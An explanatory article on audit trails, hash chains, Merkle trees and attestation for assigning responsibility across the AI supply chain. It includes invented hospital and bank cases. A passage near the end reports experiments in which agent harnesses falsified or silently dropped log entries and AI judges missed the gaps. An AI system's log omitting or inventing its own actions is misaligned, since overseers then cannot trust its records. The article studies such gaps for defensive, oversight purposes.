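# Audit trails and cryptographic attestation for accountability in AI development

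## Why responsibility is hard to assign when many people and firms shape a model

An audit trail in AI development is a chronological record of what happened to a model and who decided it, including which data went into it, which training runs changed it, who tested it and who approved its release. Its advocates want the record to be tamper-evident, so that someone who checks it later can detect alterations even if nothing prevented them. Cryptographic attestation is a companion technique in which a person, program or processor signs a claim about the model with a secret key, so that others can check where the claim came from. Both ideas are older than modern AI, but researchers have turned to them because few organizations now build an AI product alone, and when a product causes harm it is often unclear whose work was at fault.

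*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how many organizations are involved. It draws on over 13,000 public documents, dated between November 2022 and October 2026, to map a network of about 9,700 organizations that supply, finance, regulate or otherwise deal with one another. The count is uncertain, since it falls to 4,520 when names that appear rarely are filtered out, and private deals are missing from the data.

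### One model from data to deployment

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes NoteAssist, a fictional assistant that drafts notes after a doctor's visit. If we add the upstream steps and quantization, its history might run as follows.

Data suppliers collect web pages, books and medical text, and paid annotators label some of it. They know where the material came from and on what terms, but rarely which products will depend on it. A base-model developer filters and mixes the data, then pretrains a large language model (trains it on a vast body of text to give it general ability). The developer knows its own training run in detail but little about the clinics where the model will be used. A vendor then fine-tunes the model (continues training it on a smaller, specialized set) using visit notes and discharge summaries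 without patients' names. The vendor has those notes and whatever documentation the developer chose to publish, but typically can't see the pretraining data.

Next, the vendor, a hosting company or a volunteer quantizes the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers set by training) at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This produces a new file whose answers can differ from the original's, and whoever made it may never have seen the tests that the original passed. Evaluators then score the outputs of the version they received for note quality and safety, but they cannot be sure that the hospital will run the same version. Working from a report, a committee of the hospital's clinical leaders approves a limited rollout in adult primary care. Finally, the hospital's engineers connect the model to the health record system and write prompt templates, the standing instructions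 that accompany each request, and clinicians accept, edit or overwrite the drafts.

Several months later in the scenario, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many in cases where the clinician had used the assistant. The notes used for fine-tuning may have contained too few such follow-ups, quantization may have degraded the model, an engineer may have changed a template, or clinicians may have trusted the drafts too readily. Different people would be responsible under each explanation, and none of them has the facts to rule out the other explanations.

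### What each party can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organization generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but very little beyond that. The chain can also differ from one use to the next, because the output of one service may trigger a call to another, so a list of participants drawn up in advance may be wrong for a particular use.

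Standing instructions are a small, clear example of the problem. Every firm between the developer and the user can add its own, and *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such instructions, points out that each firm sees only what it added. NoteAssist's vendor might have told the model to keep summaries short without anyone at the hospital knowing.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as a graph. Each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from each component to anything built from it. The maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* steps back, and anything that passes between more distant ancestors is a hidden interaction. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model on hospital notes that were already in its pretraining data. The model may then be overconfident on those cases, and the vendor has no reason to check for the overlap.

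Their point about mixing matters even more for record-keeping. They compare AI components to a soup, because the components blend when combined, whereas Lego bricks keep their shape. Two different sets of operations for making the components can yield final models with the same behaviour, so the behaviour does not identify the history. If an investigator cannot reconstruct that history from the finished model, someone has to record it as it happens.

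### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. According to Cobbe and colleagues' summary of her argument, groups and organizations produce computer systems, often with components from elsewhere, so no one person can account for all the workings. Software vendors made this worse by claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products did.

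Cobbe and colleagues think AI services make responsibility harder to assign. The vendor Nissenbaum described assembled the parts and shipped a finished product, but a firm that uses a model through an online service depends on other organizations that keep control of their parts and can change them at will after the contract is signed.

Division of labour also changes what people regard as their job. Engineers build large systems out of modules, which others can use without knowing what is inside them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the harms their systems might enable. One engineer near the start of the supply chain compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because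 I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle, who assembled translation demos from open-source parts, did not accept full responsibility for the parts and placed final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. Further down the chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality firm with defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

To Widder and Nafus, the speakers seemed to believe they were stating facts rather than making excuses. The researchers interviewed 27 people, some found through existing contacts, so the interviews show how this reasoning works but not how common it is. *No One to Blame* (2026), which also draws on interviews, describes the same pattern between firms, where each organizational boundary gives an actor a chance to deflect blame onto another. It adds that AI agents now complicate this further by starting other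 agents, which lengthens the chain faster than any single actor can trace it.

### What accountability needs besides a record

Cobbe and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, which deliberates on it and may impose consequences. The forum could be a regulator, a court or the hospital's own review board. Even a perfect log of NoteAssist's history would not make the vendor accountable if the vendor no longer existed, if no body had the authority to question it, or if its contract freed it from any penalty.

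The forum needs records to know what to ask about. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how it came to exist, and for what purpose, including the decisions behind it. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would cover only how the system worked. The review board would also want to know why the committee confined the rollout to adult primary care, and who later extended it.

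The argument for a shared record then goes like this:

1. Several parties shape a model, and nobody can reliably work out their contributions from the finished model.
2. Each party sees its own work and that of its near neighbours, and little else.
3. A forum can assign responsibility fairly only if it knows who did what, when, and on whose authority.
4. Private files and memories, gathered after a harm, do not reliably supply that knowledge, because they are scattered and their owners have reasons to be selective.
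5. So the parties should record changes and approvals as they happen, in a form that links up across organizations and that no single party can quietly rewrite.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported. Premise 4 has less support. Ojewale and colleagues report that the relevant details are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. This is plausible, but their two worked cases are invented, and they do not measure how often investigations fail because records are missing. "Shared" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, since each firm could keep its own log and use common identifiers.

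Even if every premise holds, it follows only that a record is necessary, not that it is sufficient. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the organization that uses the system. A supplier may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realize that it has created a risk; or the risk may appear only when the components are combined. A shared record helps when a supplier withholds information, and it lets investigators reconstruct a harmful combination afterwards, but it cannot warn anyone of a risk that nobody had recognized. Cobbe and colleagues add that a firm does not know what to keep if it does not know who will later question it.

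### Why existing documentation falls short

AI developers already document a good deal. A model card is a short published description of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. People usually compile it by hand for a particular release and don't update it afterward. NoteAssist's card might accurately describe the model the vendor shipped in March but not show which prompt template was live in October. Another limitation, according to Cobbe and colleagues, is that documents about a single stage are of limited help when the missing information concerns the connections between firms.

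Experiment trackers automatically log the settings, data versions, code versions and scores of each training run. They are far more detailed than a model card, and a developer can use them to repeat a run. But developers built them for developers, and a tracker usually wouldn't show who approved the model for use in a clinic, or which missing test somebody agreed to overlook. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping the tracker's technical events and adding approvals to the same timeline, tied to the same model version.

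### Who gets the blame

A log entry names the person who carried out the logged action. In many firms that will be a junior engineer or a compliance officer working to a deadline that someone else set and nobody logged. Lecture slides by Kroll (2020) use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who are present only to take the blame for a system's failures. Widder and Nafus found that some responsible-AI work already falls to low-status staff, who would presumably fill in the audit forms too.

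Records could weaken outside scrutiny too. External audits and investigative reporting have been central to exposing discrimination by deployed AI systems, and a firm with a flawless internal log may find it easier to turn outsiders away. Ojewale and colleagues concede that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from external watchdogs to developers and deployers, and that managers might use the logs to watch their workers. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organizations that use algorithmic systems, argues that record-keeping reshapes oversight. Keeping records involves deciding which aspects of a system can be documented, and the risk is that attention stays on those aspects.

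Ojewale and colleagues propose logging decisions along with actions. Their design records a named owner, a reason and a scope for every approval or waiver, so an executive who waived a safety test appears in the same timeline as the engineer who deployed the model. They would also log access to the log itself, and they say the trail for NoteAssist would not replace clinical chart review or external audit. That fits with *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German-language study of automated decisions in organizations, which holds that accountability needs forums both inside and outside the organization.

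Audit trails are a reasonable answer in principle, but they depend on firms logging the decisions of senior staff, who also control the logging, and on outsiders being able to read the logs. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour, so the case for them so far rests on their design rather than on experience.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The proposal uses three technical tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula takes data of any length, from one word to the weights of a large model, and returns a string of fixed length. SHA-256, the formula in the demonstration software of Ojewale and colleagues, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins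 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an evaluator who writes down the hash of the model she tested can later check whether the hospital is running that exact file. The hash doesn't show who made the file, and anyone can compute it.

A key pair supplies the missing link to a person or organization. It consists of two numbers, or sets of numbers, that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The keys are mathematically related, but computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and an attacker would have to find those primes. A toy version with the primes 3 and 11 has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use products of more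 than 600 digits.

To make a digital signature, the signer hashes the document and transforms the hash with the private key. Suppose the hash is 4. In the toy scheme, the signer raises it to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker who has the document and the public key raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33, gets the remainder 4, and compares it with her own hash of the document. If the document has changed, its hash will differ and the check will fail. If the check passes, someone with the private key signed this exact document, though its contents may still be false.

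### Three meanings of "attestation"

Writers on AI records use "attestation" for three easily confused things. The first is a person's formal declaration, such as a manager's statement that the training data were properly licensed; Ojewale and colleagues use the word this way. The second, a build attestation, is a signed statement about the inputs and process that produced a file, usually issued by the software that ran the process. The third, a hardware attestation, is a report on which software was loaded in a protected part of a processor, signed with a key rooted in the chip. A hardware attestation can show which program was loaded, which a manager may be unable to check, but it cannot show that an evaluation was complete. A manager can declare that it was, but anyone who relies on the declaration is trusting the manager's honesty and knowledge. Trust in a build attestation depends on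 the security of the build system, and trust in a hardware attestation depends on the chip's design and how its manufacturer handles the keys.

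## What a record of changes and approvals contains

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed audit trails running from the definition of the problem to the analysis of accidents, but described them as "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues supplied much of the missing detail. They listed events to log at each stage of a model's life, defined a common format for the entries, and provided a small program that writes some of the entries.

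### Events from pretraining to monitoring

A developer that pretrains a model would log the source, collection method and licence of each part of the training data, the rules for filtering it, and the version of the dataset used. For each model it releases, it would add the training settings and the test results used to justify the release. The log would also name whoever approved the training run, allowed an exception for a data source, or decided which variants to publish.

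A firm that builds on someone else's model starts its own audit trail when it picks that model. The firm records the model's exact version, whether it uses an online service or a downloaded copy, the licence, the documentation it relied on, the uses it intends and excludes, and who will own the system in production. Ojewale and colleagues want this choice recorded because the firm inherits the model's limitations and depends on a supplier that may change things later.

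The next stage is adaptation. Some firms fine-tune the model, and others leave the weights alone and change the prompt templates, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules around them. The proposal treats all of these as versioned items, so the record shows who edited a prompt and when, just as it does for a training run. This matters because an engineer can rewrite a prompt in minutes without touching the model file. The firm also logs its test results, what the tests covered, and who judged the system ready.

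At deployment, an entry links the approved version to a particular installation and records its settings, its permitted users, and who can change it or roll it back. Monitoring then adds usage data, periodic checks, and incidents. For each incident, the log should show when someone noticed it, who handled it, what evidence they consulted, and what they decided.

### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. The capture layer consists of emitters, which are small pieces of code attached to training, deployment and serving tools. Emitters write an entry whenever something happens. The store layer keeps the entries in sequence and links them with hashes. It can also hold signed pointers to entries that another firm keeps private. In the use layer, auditors check the hashes, filter the entries for one model or deployment, and export what they need.

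An emitter can't detect that a committee has agreed to something, so people have to enter their decisions themselves. An Approval authorizes a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An Attestation is a person's formal declaration. Each entry names an owner and gives a reason or statement, though the format can't ensure that a reason is good. It also lists the models, datasets or deployments it covers and any conditions, such as permitted countries or user groups, and can link to a risk assessment or test report.

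### The fields of an entry

All entries share one core schema, which is a fixed list of fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id | A unique label for the entry |
| timestamp | The date and time, in a standard format |
| system | The system involved, such as a training pipeline |
| actor | The person or program that acted |
| event_type | For example FineTuneStart, Approval or IncidentOpened |
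| model_id | The model version |
| dataset_id | The dataset version |
| deployment_id | The particular installation |
| details | Whatever is specific to the event, such as settings, scores or reasons |
| prev_hash | The hash of the previous entry |
| curr_hash | The hash of this entry's content combined with prev_hash |
| sig (optional) | The writer's digital signature |

Three identifiers, for the model, dataset and deployment, link the entries. An investigator who starts from a complaint can look up the deployment and use its model_id to find the tests, the training run, the dataset and the approvals. If the deployment entry listed only "latest mortgage model", the investigator could not trace the model any further, even if the training tools had logged millions of measurements.

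Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant log entries contains it, then the log cannot show whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it records.

Ordinary model names make poor identifiers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 148 naming practices. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared neither in the version name nor in the documentation. A model_id therefore needs to be tied to the hash of one exact file, and every team and firm along the chain has to use the same model_id.

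### Requiring an approval before deployment

A profile adds rules to the core schema for a particular sector or level of risk. In Ojewale and colleagues' example, a high-risk profile requires an in-scope Approval before any DeploymentCompleted event. To check this, a program would search for an earlier Approval with the same model_id and deployment_id as each DeploymentCompleted entry. It would then compare the Approval's conditions with the actual users and dates, and report a violation if no Approval matched. This works only if the conditions are recorded in structured fields, because a program can't reliably interpret free text such as "small pilot for now".

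Nian and colleagues point out that the proposal records approvals but does not specify a policy engine, the software that evaluates such rules. The example rule also covers only DeploymentCompleted events, but when an engineer changes a prompt on a running system, the emitter writes ServingConfigChanged. A firm could therefore get a model approved, deploy it, and then rewrite its instructions without breaking the rule. A sensible profile would cover configuration changes too.

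### The bank chatbot

BankGPT, one of the paper's two invented cases, is an assistant that answers mortgage questions while human loan officers make the lending decisions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find that the mortgage it recommended does not suit the customer's income and risk profile. Ojewale and colleagues describe the entries this case would produce but give no dates, so the dates and details below are illustrative.

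| No. | Date | Event | Actor or owner | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Approval | Model risk committee | Base model and customer-service transcripts, for fine-tuning |
| 2 | 19 January | FineTuneStart | Engineer A | Start of training for mortgage-v1 |
| 3 | 26 January | Evaluation | Engineer A | Scores for mortgage-v1 with prompt template T1; no cases with irregular income |
| 4 | 2 February | RiskWaiver | Head of digital channels | No irregular-income test needed for the web pilot, until 31 March |
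| 5 | 3 February | Approval | Model risk committee | mortgage-v1 with T1, for 5% of web users |
| 6 | 5 February | DeploymentCompleted | Deployment pipeline | mortgage-v1 with T1, live for 5% of web users |
| 7 | 10 March | ServingConfigChanged | Engineer B | T2 in place of T1; reason: "shorter answers" |
| 8 | 17 March | Approval | Model risk committee | mortgage-v1 for all web and mobile users, citing entry 3 |
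| 9 | 18 March | RolloutChanged | Deployment pipeline | mortgage-v1 live for all web and mobile users |
| 10 | 15 June | IncidentOpened | Compliance team | Complaint about a conversation on 9 April |

On 9 April the customer was talking to mortgage-v1 with prompt template T2. Entry 6 records the model going live, entry 7 records the change of template, and no later entry records a change to either. The model risk committee approved the rollout to all users on 17 March. The template change came five weeks after the committee first approved a deployment and one week before its second approval.

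The second approval looks like the weak point because it cites a January test that used T1, and the log contains no test of T2. The waiver covered only the web pilot and expired on 31 March, so by 9 April the bank was advising every customer without the test its own rules required. The example profile rule would not have detected these problems, because an approval did precede the deployment.

The log doesn't show whether the committee knew about T2 or whether anyone noticed that the waiver had expired, so the bank would have to interview the people involved. It also doesn't show that T2 caused the bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. The bank could put the customer's questions to the model with each template and compare the answers, but it would need the text of the conversation. The prototype built by Ojewale and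 colleagues stores only hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, so the text would have to come from a separate, more restricted log.

### The prototype and its cost

The prototype, llm-audit-trail, is an open-source Python library. Its training component is a callback, a function that the training program runs at set points, which logs the settings, scores and saved versions of each run. Developers who use Hugging Face's Trainer, a common training tool, can add it in a line or two. The serving component is middleware, code that sits between incoming requests and the model, and it logs the time taken along with the hashes. A command-line tool records human decisions through three commands (approve, waive and attest), with the owner, reason, scope and conditions of each. Everything goes into one text file, and a short function recomputes the hashes and reports the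 first mismatch. This check can't detect changes by someone who rewrites the whole file and recomputes the hashes.

The paper concludes that firms can add such a layer with "modest effort". The code partly supports this, since attaching the callback clearly takes little work. But Ojewale and colleagues report no user study or overhead measurements, and the harder work is probably getting several teams to agree on identifiers and busy committee members to file their decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails*, a short guide to the technique, warns of slower development, custom integration work and terabytes of stored records, but it also gives no measurements.

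Nian and colleagues cite a measurement for a related system, Aegis, which checks and logs AI agents' tool calls (a model's requests to run a program or use an outside service) before they run. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, a small fraction of the time a language model usually takes to respond. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but nobody has measured the staff time.

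### What developers log today

Research suggests that firms would be starting with limited records. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) examined 110 open-source applications and found less logging than in ordinary software written in Java, C# or C/C++. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, machine-learning code has the most logging statements in the training phase and the fewest in deployment. BankGPT would need the opposite, since its most important entries concerned a prompt and a rollout. Developers do explain some prompt changes in the notes they attach to code edits. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) sorted 204 of these notes by hand and classed some as general because they gave little information about the purpose of the change.

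*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) reports a survey of practitioners on whether their logging supported responsible-AI principles. Of the 12 who replied, many knew the principles but made little use of logs to monitor them. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU, two of them in banking, about data quality and regulation. The practitioners described fragmented pipelines, unclear boundaries between technical and legal teams, and work that tended to happen in reaction to audits.

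These samples are small, and open-source projects may log less than a regulated bank does. None of the studies covers an organization that already keeps the proposed kind of trail. Similar tools are appearing. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a package that logs an AI agent's tool calls, data access and approvals, but the package's publication doesn't show that anyone relies on it.

### Events that nobody logs

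If Engineer B had edited the template directly on the server, where no emitter was running, entry 7 would not exist. The other nine entries would still be in order with matching hashes, and the investigators would conclude that T1 was live on 9 April. They would test T1, perhaps find nothing wrong with it, and rule out the prompt as the cause. This incomplete log would do more harm than an obviously messy one because nobody would have a reason to doubt it.

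Hashes and signatures cannot fix this, since they protect only the entries that someone wrote. Some designers say so openly: *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logger for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that the limit applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Applied to the bank, it goes like this:

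1. Imagine two histories. In the first, every change to BankGPT had an approval. In the second, an engineer also made an unapproved change and left it out of the log.
2. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes and signatures.
3. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both.
4. "Every change had an approval" is true in the first history and false in the second, so a reliable auditor can neither confirm nor reject it.

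Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same problem on coding agents. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, and it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason were missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model. Two AI models asked to judge whether the logs were faithful could not tell those with a missing reply from faithful ones.

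These experiments concern agents performing tasks, not the development of models, so the percentages don't apply to a bank's training pipeline. Zhao's argument still applies there, because it depends only on who writes the log.

### Ways to catch or prevent missing entries

The easiest remedy is to make gaps visible within the log itself. If every FineTuneStart must have a matching FineTuneEnd, a missing entry is easy to spot. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a profile could also require checks for drift (a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance) at fixed intervals, which would make skipped checks visible too. But if someone trains a model without logging anything, the log will contain no unmatched entry to reveal it.

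A stronger remedy is to make the deployment system reject unlogged changes. Only that system would hold the credentials to alter the live service. An engineer would submit a change, and the system would check for a valid approval, write the log entry and then apply the change. If it could not write the entry, it would not apply the change. *Mandato* (2026) applies this approach to the actions of AI agents and treats any gap in the log as a defect. The planned test restarts components and cuts off services while checking that every action still has an entry, but the paper reports no results yet.

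Such a gate would have stopped or recorded the switch to T2. However, when the logging service fails, nobody can deploy anything, including an urgent fix for a dangerous fault. Most firms would want an emergency override, which would need its own log. An administrator with direct access to the servers could still bypass the gate.

Comparing the log with an independent record can reveal some activity that was never logged. Financial auditors already compare a company's books with outside records to check whether anything is missing and whether the recorded events happened. For model training, the outside record could be the cloud provider's bill. If a bank paid for 400 hours of processor time in a week with no FineTuneStart entry, someone may have trained a model without logging it. If the log includes a large training run that isn't on the bill, either the run took place elsewhere or someone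 invented the entry.

The best evidence for this method again comes from Dai and colleagues, who kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between harness and model. On one set of runs, with the checking rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. A cloud bill would do much worse, because it shows hours and accounts, not which data someone used or why. It would also miss a prompt change, since editing a template uses almost no computing time. To catch prompt changes, the bank could have a separate team record the hash of the live template every hour.

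Zhao points out that supporting the claim that every change was approved and disproving it require different amounts of evidence. One authenticated change with no match in a complete list of approvals disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor needs an independent record that would have captured any violation. If that record is lost, the auditor should report the claim as "undecidable" and name the missing record.

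Approvals need a second record too. The prototype's command-line tool prompts for the owner's name, so the entry shows that someone typed the name, not that the owner agreed. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation of an outgoing email, but the separate server that grants permissions has no matching grant. Under that firm's policy, the email is a violation despite the logged confirmation. The bank could similarly compare its Approval entries with the committee's minutes.

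A gate for deployments and configuration changes, with billing checks for training runs, would cover most technical events. Spoken decisions are harder to capture. If the head of digital channels tells an engineer over lunch to skip the irregular-income test, and nobody files a waiver, no other system will record the conversation. An auditor could only notice that the test is missing, and only if the profile required it.

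## How a log is made tamper-evident

The people with access to a log often include some who are embarrassed by its entries and may want to change them. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since about 1990, mostly for business records and computer security, and AI audit trails use their methods almost unchanged.

### Hash chains

In the format of Ojewale and colleagues, the prev_hash and curr_hash fields link each entry to the one before it in a hash chain:

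hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), starting from h₀ = "GENESIS"

Here hᵢ is the curr_hash of entry *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is its prev_hash, eᵢ is its content, and ‖ means the program joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them.

A toy rule can stand in for SHA-256 to show how an edit changes the hashes. It triples the previous hash, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45, 7 and 30 give the hashes 12, 81, 50 and 80. If someone changes the second entry from 45 to 46, the hashes become 12, 82, 53 and 89, so every hash from the edit onwards is different. With this rule, a forger could restore the later hashes by also changing the third entry from 7 to 4, which brings its hash back to 50. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

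Engineer B switched BankGPT to prompt template T2 on 10 March without an approval, and the bank's log records the switch as entry 7. On 16 June, the day after the complaint is logged, a manager inserts an Approval of T2, dated 9 March, between entries 6 and 7. Entry 7 still contains the hash of entry 6, but the entry before it is now the false approval, so the checking program reports a mismatch. If the manager corrects the link in entry 7, entry 7's own hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8.

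### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

The manager can recompute all five affected hashes, one for the false approval and four for the entries after it. The formula is public, and a laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. If the bank holds the only copy of the log, the new chain is as valid as the old one, and nobody has an original to compare it with. Signatures would make this harder, since he could not re-sign what Engineer B had written, but they are optional in the proposed format.

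He can also delete the complaint. Entry 10 is the newest, so no later entry refers to it, and the remaining nine still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the latest entries, which cover the time just before the break-in. Each hash protects only what came before it, so a checker can't detect the deletion without knowing how long the log should be.

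This contradicts Ojewale and colleagues' claim that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Their checking function receives only the log file, so it would pass the nine entries. It would also report that it had checked nine, but this would alert only an auditor who already knew there had been ten. Checking signatures wouldn't help, because the nine remaining signatures are still valid. The claim holds only if someone outside the bank knows the latest state of the log. The paper lists ways to arrange that, such as external timestamping or a ledger run by a neutral party.

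### Sending the newest hash to someone else

The newest hash depends on every earlier entry, so an outsider who holds those 32 bytes can detect a change to any of them. Suppose the bank emails its newest hash to an outside auditor on 31 March, when the log has nine entries. In June she recomputes the log's hashes and compares the ninth with the one she received. If the manager has inserted his approval, the two won't match. The complaint, however, remains unprotected until the bank sends its next hash, so the bank should send hashes often.

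Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested a similar scheme for company accounts. A firm would chain its own records and send a summary value for each period to an outside service. The service would combine many such values into one, which could be printed in a newspaper advertisement and so end up on library microfilm in many places.

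Some machines can rarely contact anyone. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted to protect what such a machine had logged before an attacker captured it. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

1. At the start, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted server.
2. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a check value over the hash chain. Nobody can compute this value without the key.
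3. It then hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only key 501. Each key is a hash of the one before, and he can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so he can't forge entries 1 to 500. The server has the first key, so it can compute the rest and check those entries. From entry 501 on, the intruder can write whatever he likes. He can also cut off the end of the log, and Ma and Tsudik point out that the server detects this only if it has the log's current length. Their design combines each new signature with a single running signature and erases the separate ones, so an intruder can't take out the signatures of entries he wants to remove.

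Schneier and Kelsey also let machines record each other's latest hashes in their logs. If the bank and its model supplier did this every day, the bank could not rewrite its March entries without a matching change in the supplier's log.

Evolving keys suit an honest owner who fears a break-in, but a bank that planned to cheat could keep a copy of the first key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore treats whoever runs the log as dishonest from the first entry. It relies on auditors who keep demanding proofs, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. Hash chains make this auditing inefficient, because the auditor has to process every entry between two states of the log. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while the paper's tree-based prototype needed 3 KB.

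### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs instead of one after another. If the hashes of the first eight entries in the bank's log are A to H, the program hashes A and B together to get AB, then does the same with C and D, E and F, and G and H. It pairs and hashes the results in the same way until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                    root
              /              \
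          ABCD                EFGH
         /    \              /    \
       AB      CD          EF      GH
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D      E    F  G    H
```

A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose an auditor holds the root, and the bank shows her entry 5, the committee's approval of the web pilot. To prove that the entry is in the log, the bank sends three hashes: F, GH and ABCD. She hashes the entry to get E, combines E with F to get EF, combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the result equals her root, entry 5 is in the log at that position. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which she can check without reading the other seven entries.

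A consistency proof shows that the bank has only added to the log since an earlier date. Say the auditor noted the root on 5 February, when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of ABCD and EF. On 17 March the log has eight entries and a new root, and the bank sends her ABCD, EF and GH. She recomputes the old root from ABCD and EF, and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If she keeps the March root, the manager's trick fails in June because his false approval would be at position 7, and he could not construct a proof linking that log to her root.

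Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere. A bank's approvals, training runs and deployments would produce events far more slowly.

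### Split views, witnesses and monitors

The auditor's root is weak evidence if the bank can deny having issued it. The operator of a transparency log therefore signs each state of the log, which consists of the number of entries, the time and the root. If the operator signs two contradictory states, anyone who holds both can prove misconduct.

A log operator can show different readers different versions of a log, called a split view, and somebody has to hold both versions to detect it. Suppose the bank keeps two versions of its log from March onwards, one for the regulator that includes an approval of T2 and one for its internal auditors that omits it. Each version only ever grows and has valid signatures, so every proof checks out for the reader who asks for it. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling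 acknowledge that a log operator could evade their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing the signed states they have received, a practice called gossip, but the specification leaves the method to future research. Witnesses make this comparison for all readers. A witness stores the last state it countersigned and countersigns a new one only if it comes with a valid consistency proof. Readers reject any state without enough countersignatures.

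If a log has five witnesses and readers require at least three countersignatures, two conflicting versions need six in total. At least one witness must therefore sign both, which an honest witness would never do. In general, if readers require *k* of *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* must cheat for both versions to be accepted. Raising the minimum from three to four out of five raises the number who must cheat from one to three. A minimum of two gives no protection, because the bank could show each version to a different pair of honest witnesses.

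Witnesses needn't read the entries, but monitors download each new one, recompute the root and look for anything suspicious. Both are necessary because witnesses can stop the bank's manager from inserting an approval among the March entries, but not from appending one in June and dating it 9 March. Every proof would be valid, but the approval would be entry 11, after a complaint from 15 June, and a monitor that compares dates with positions would flag it.

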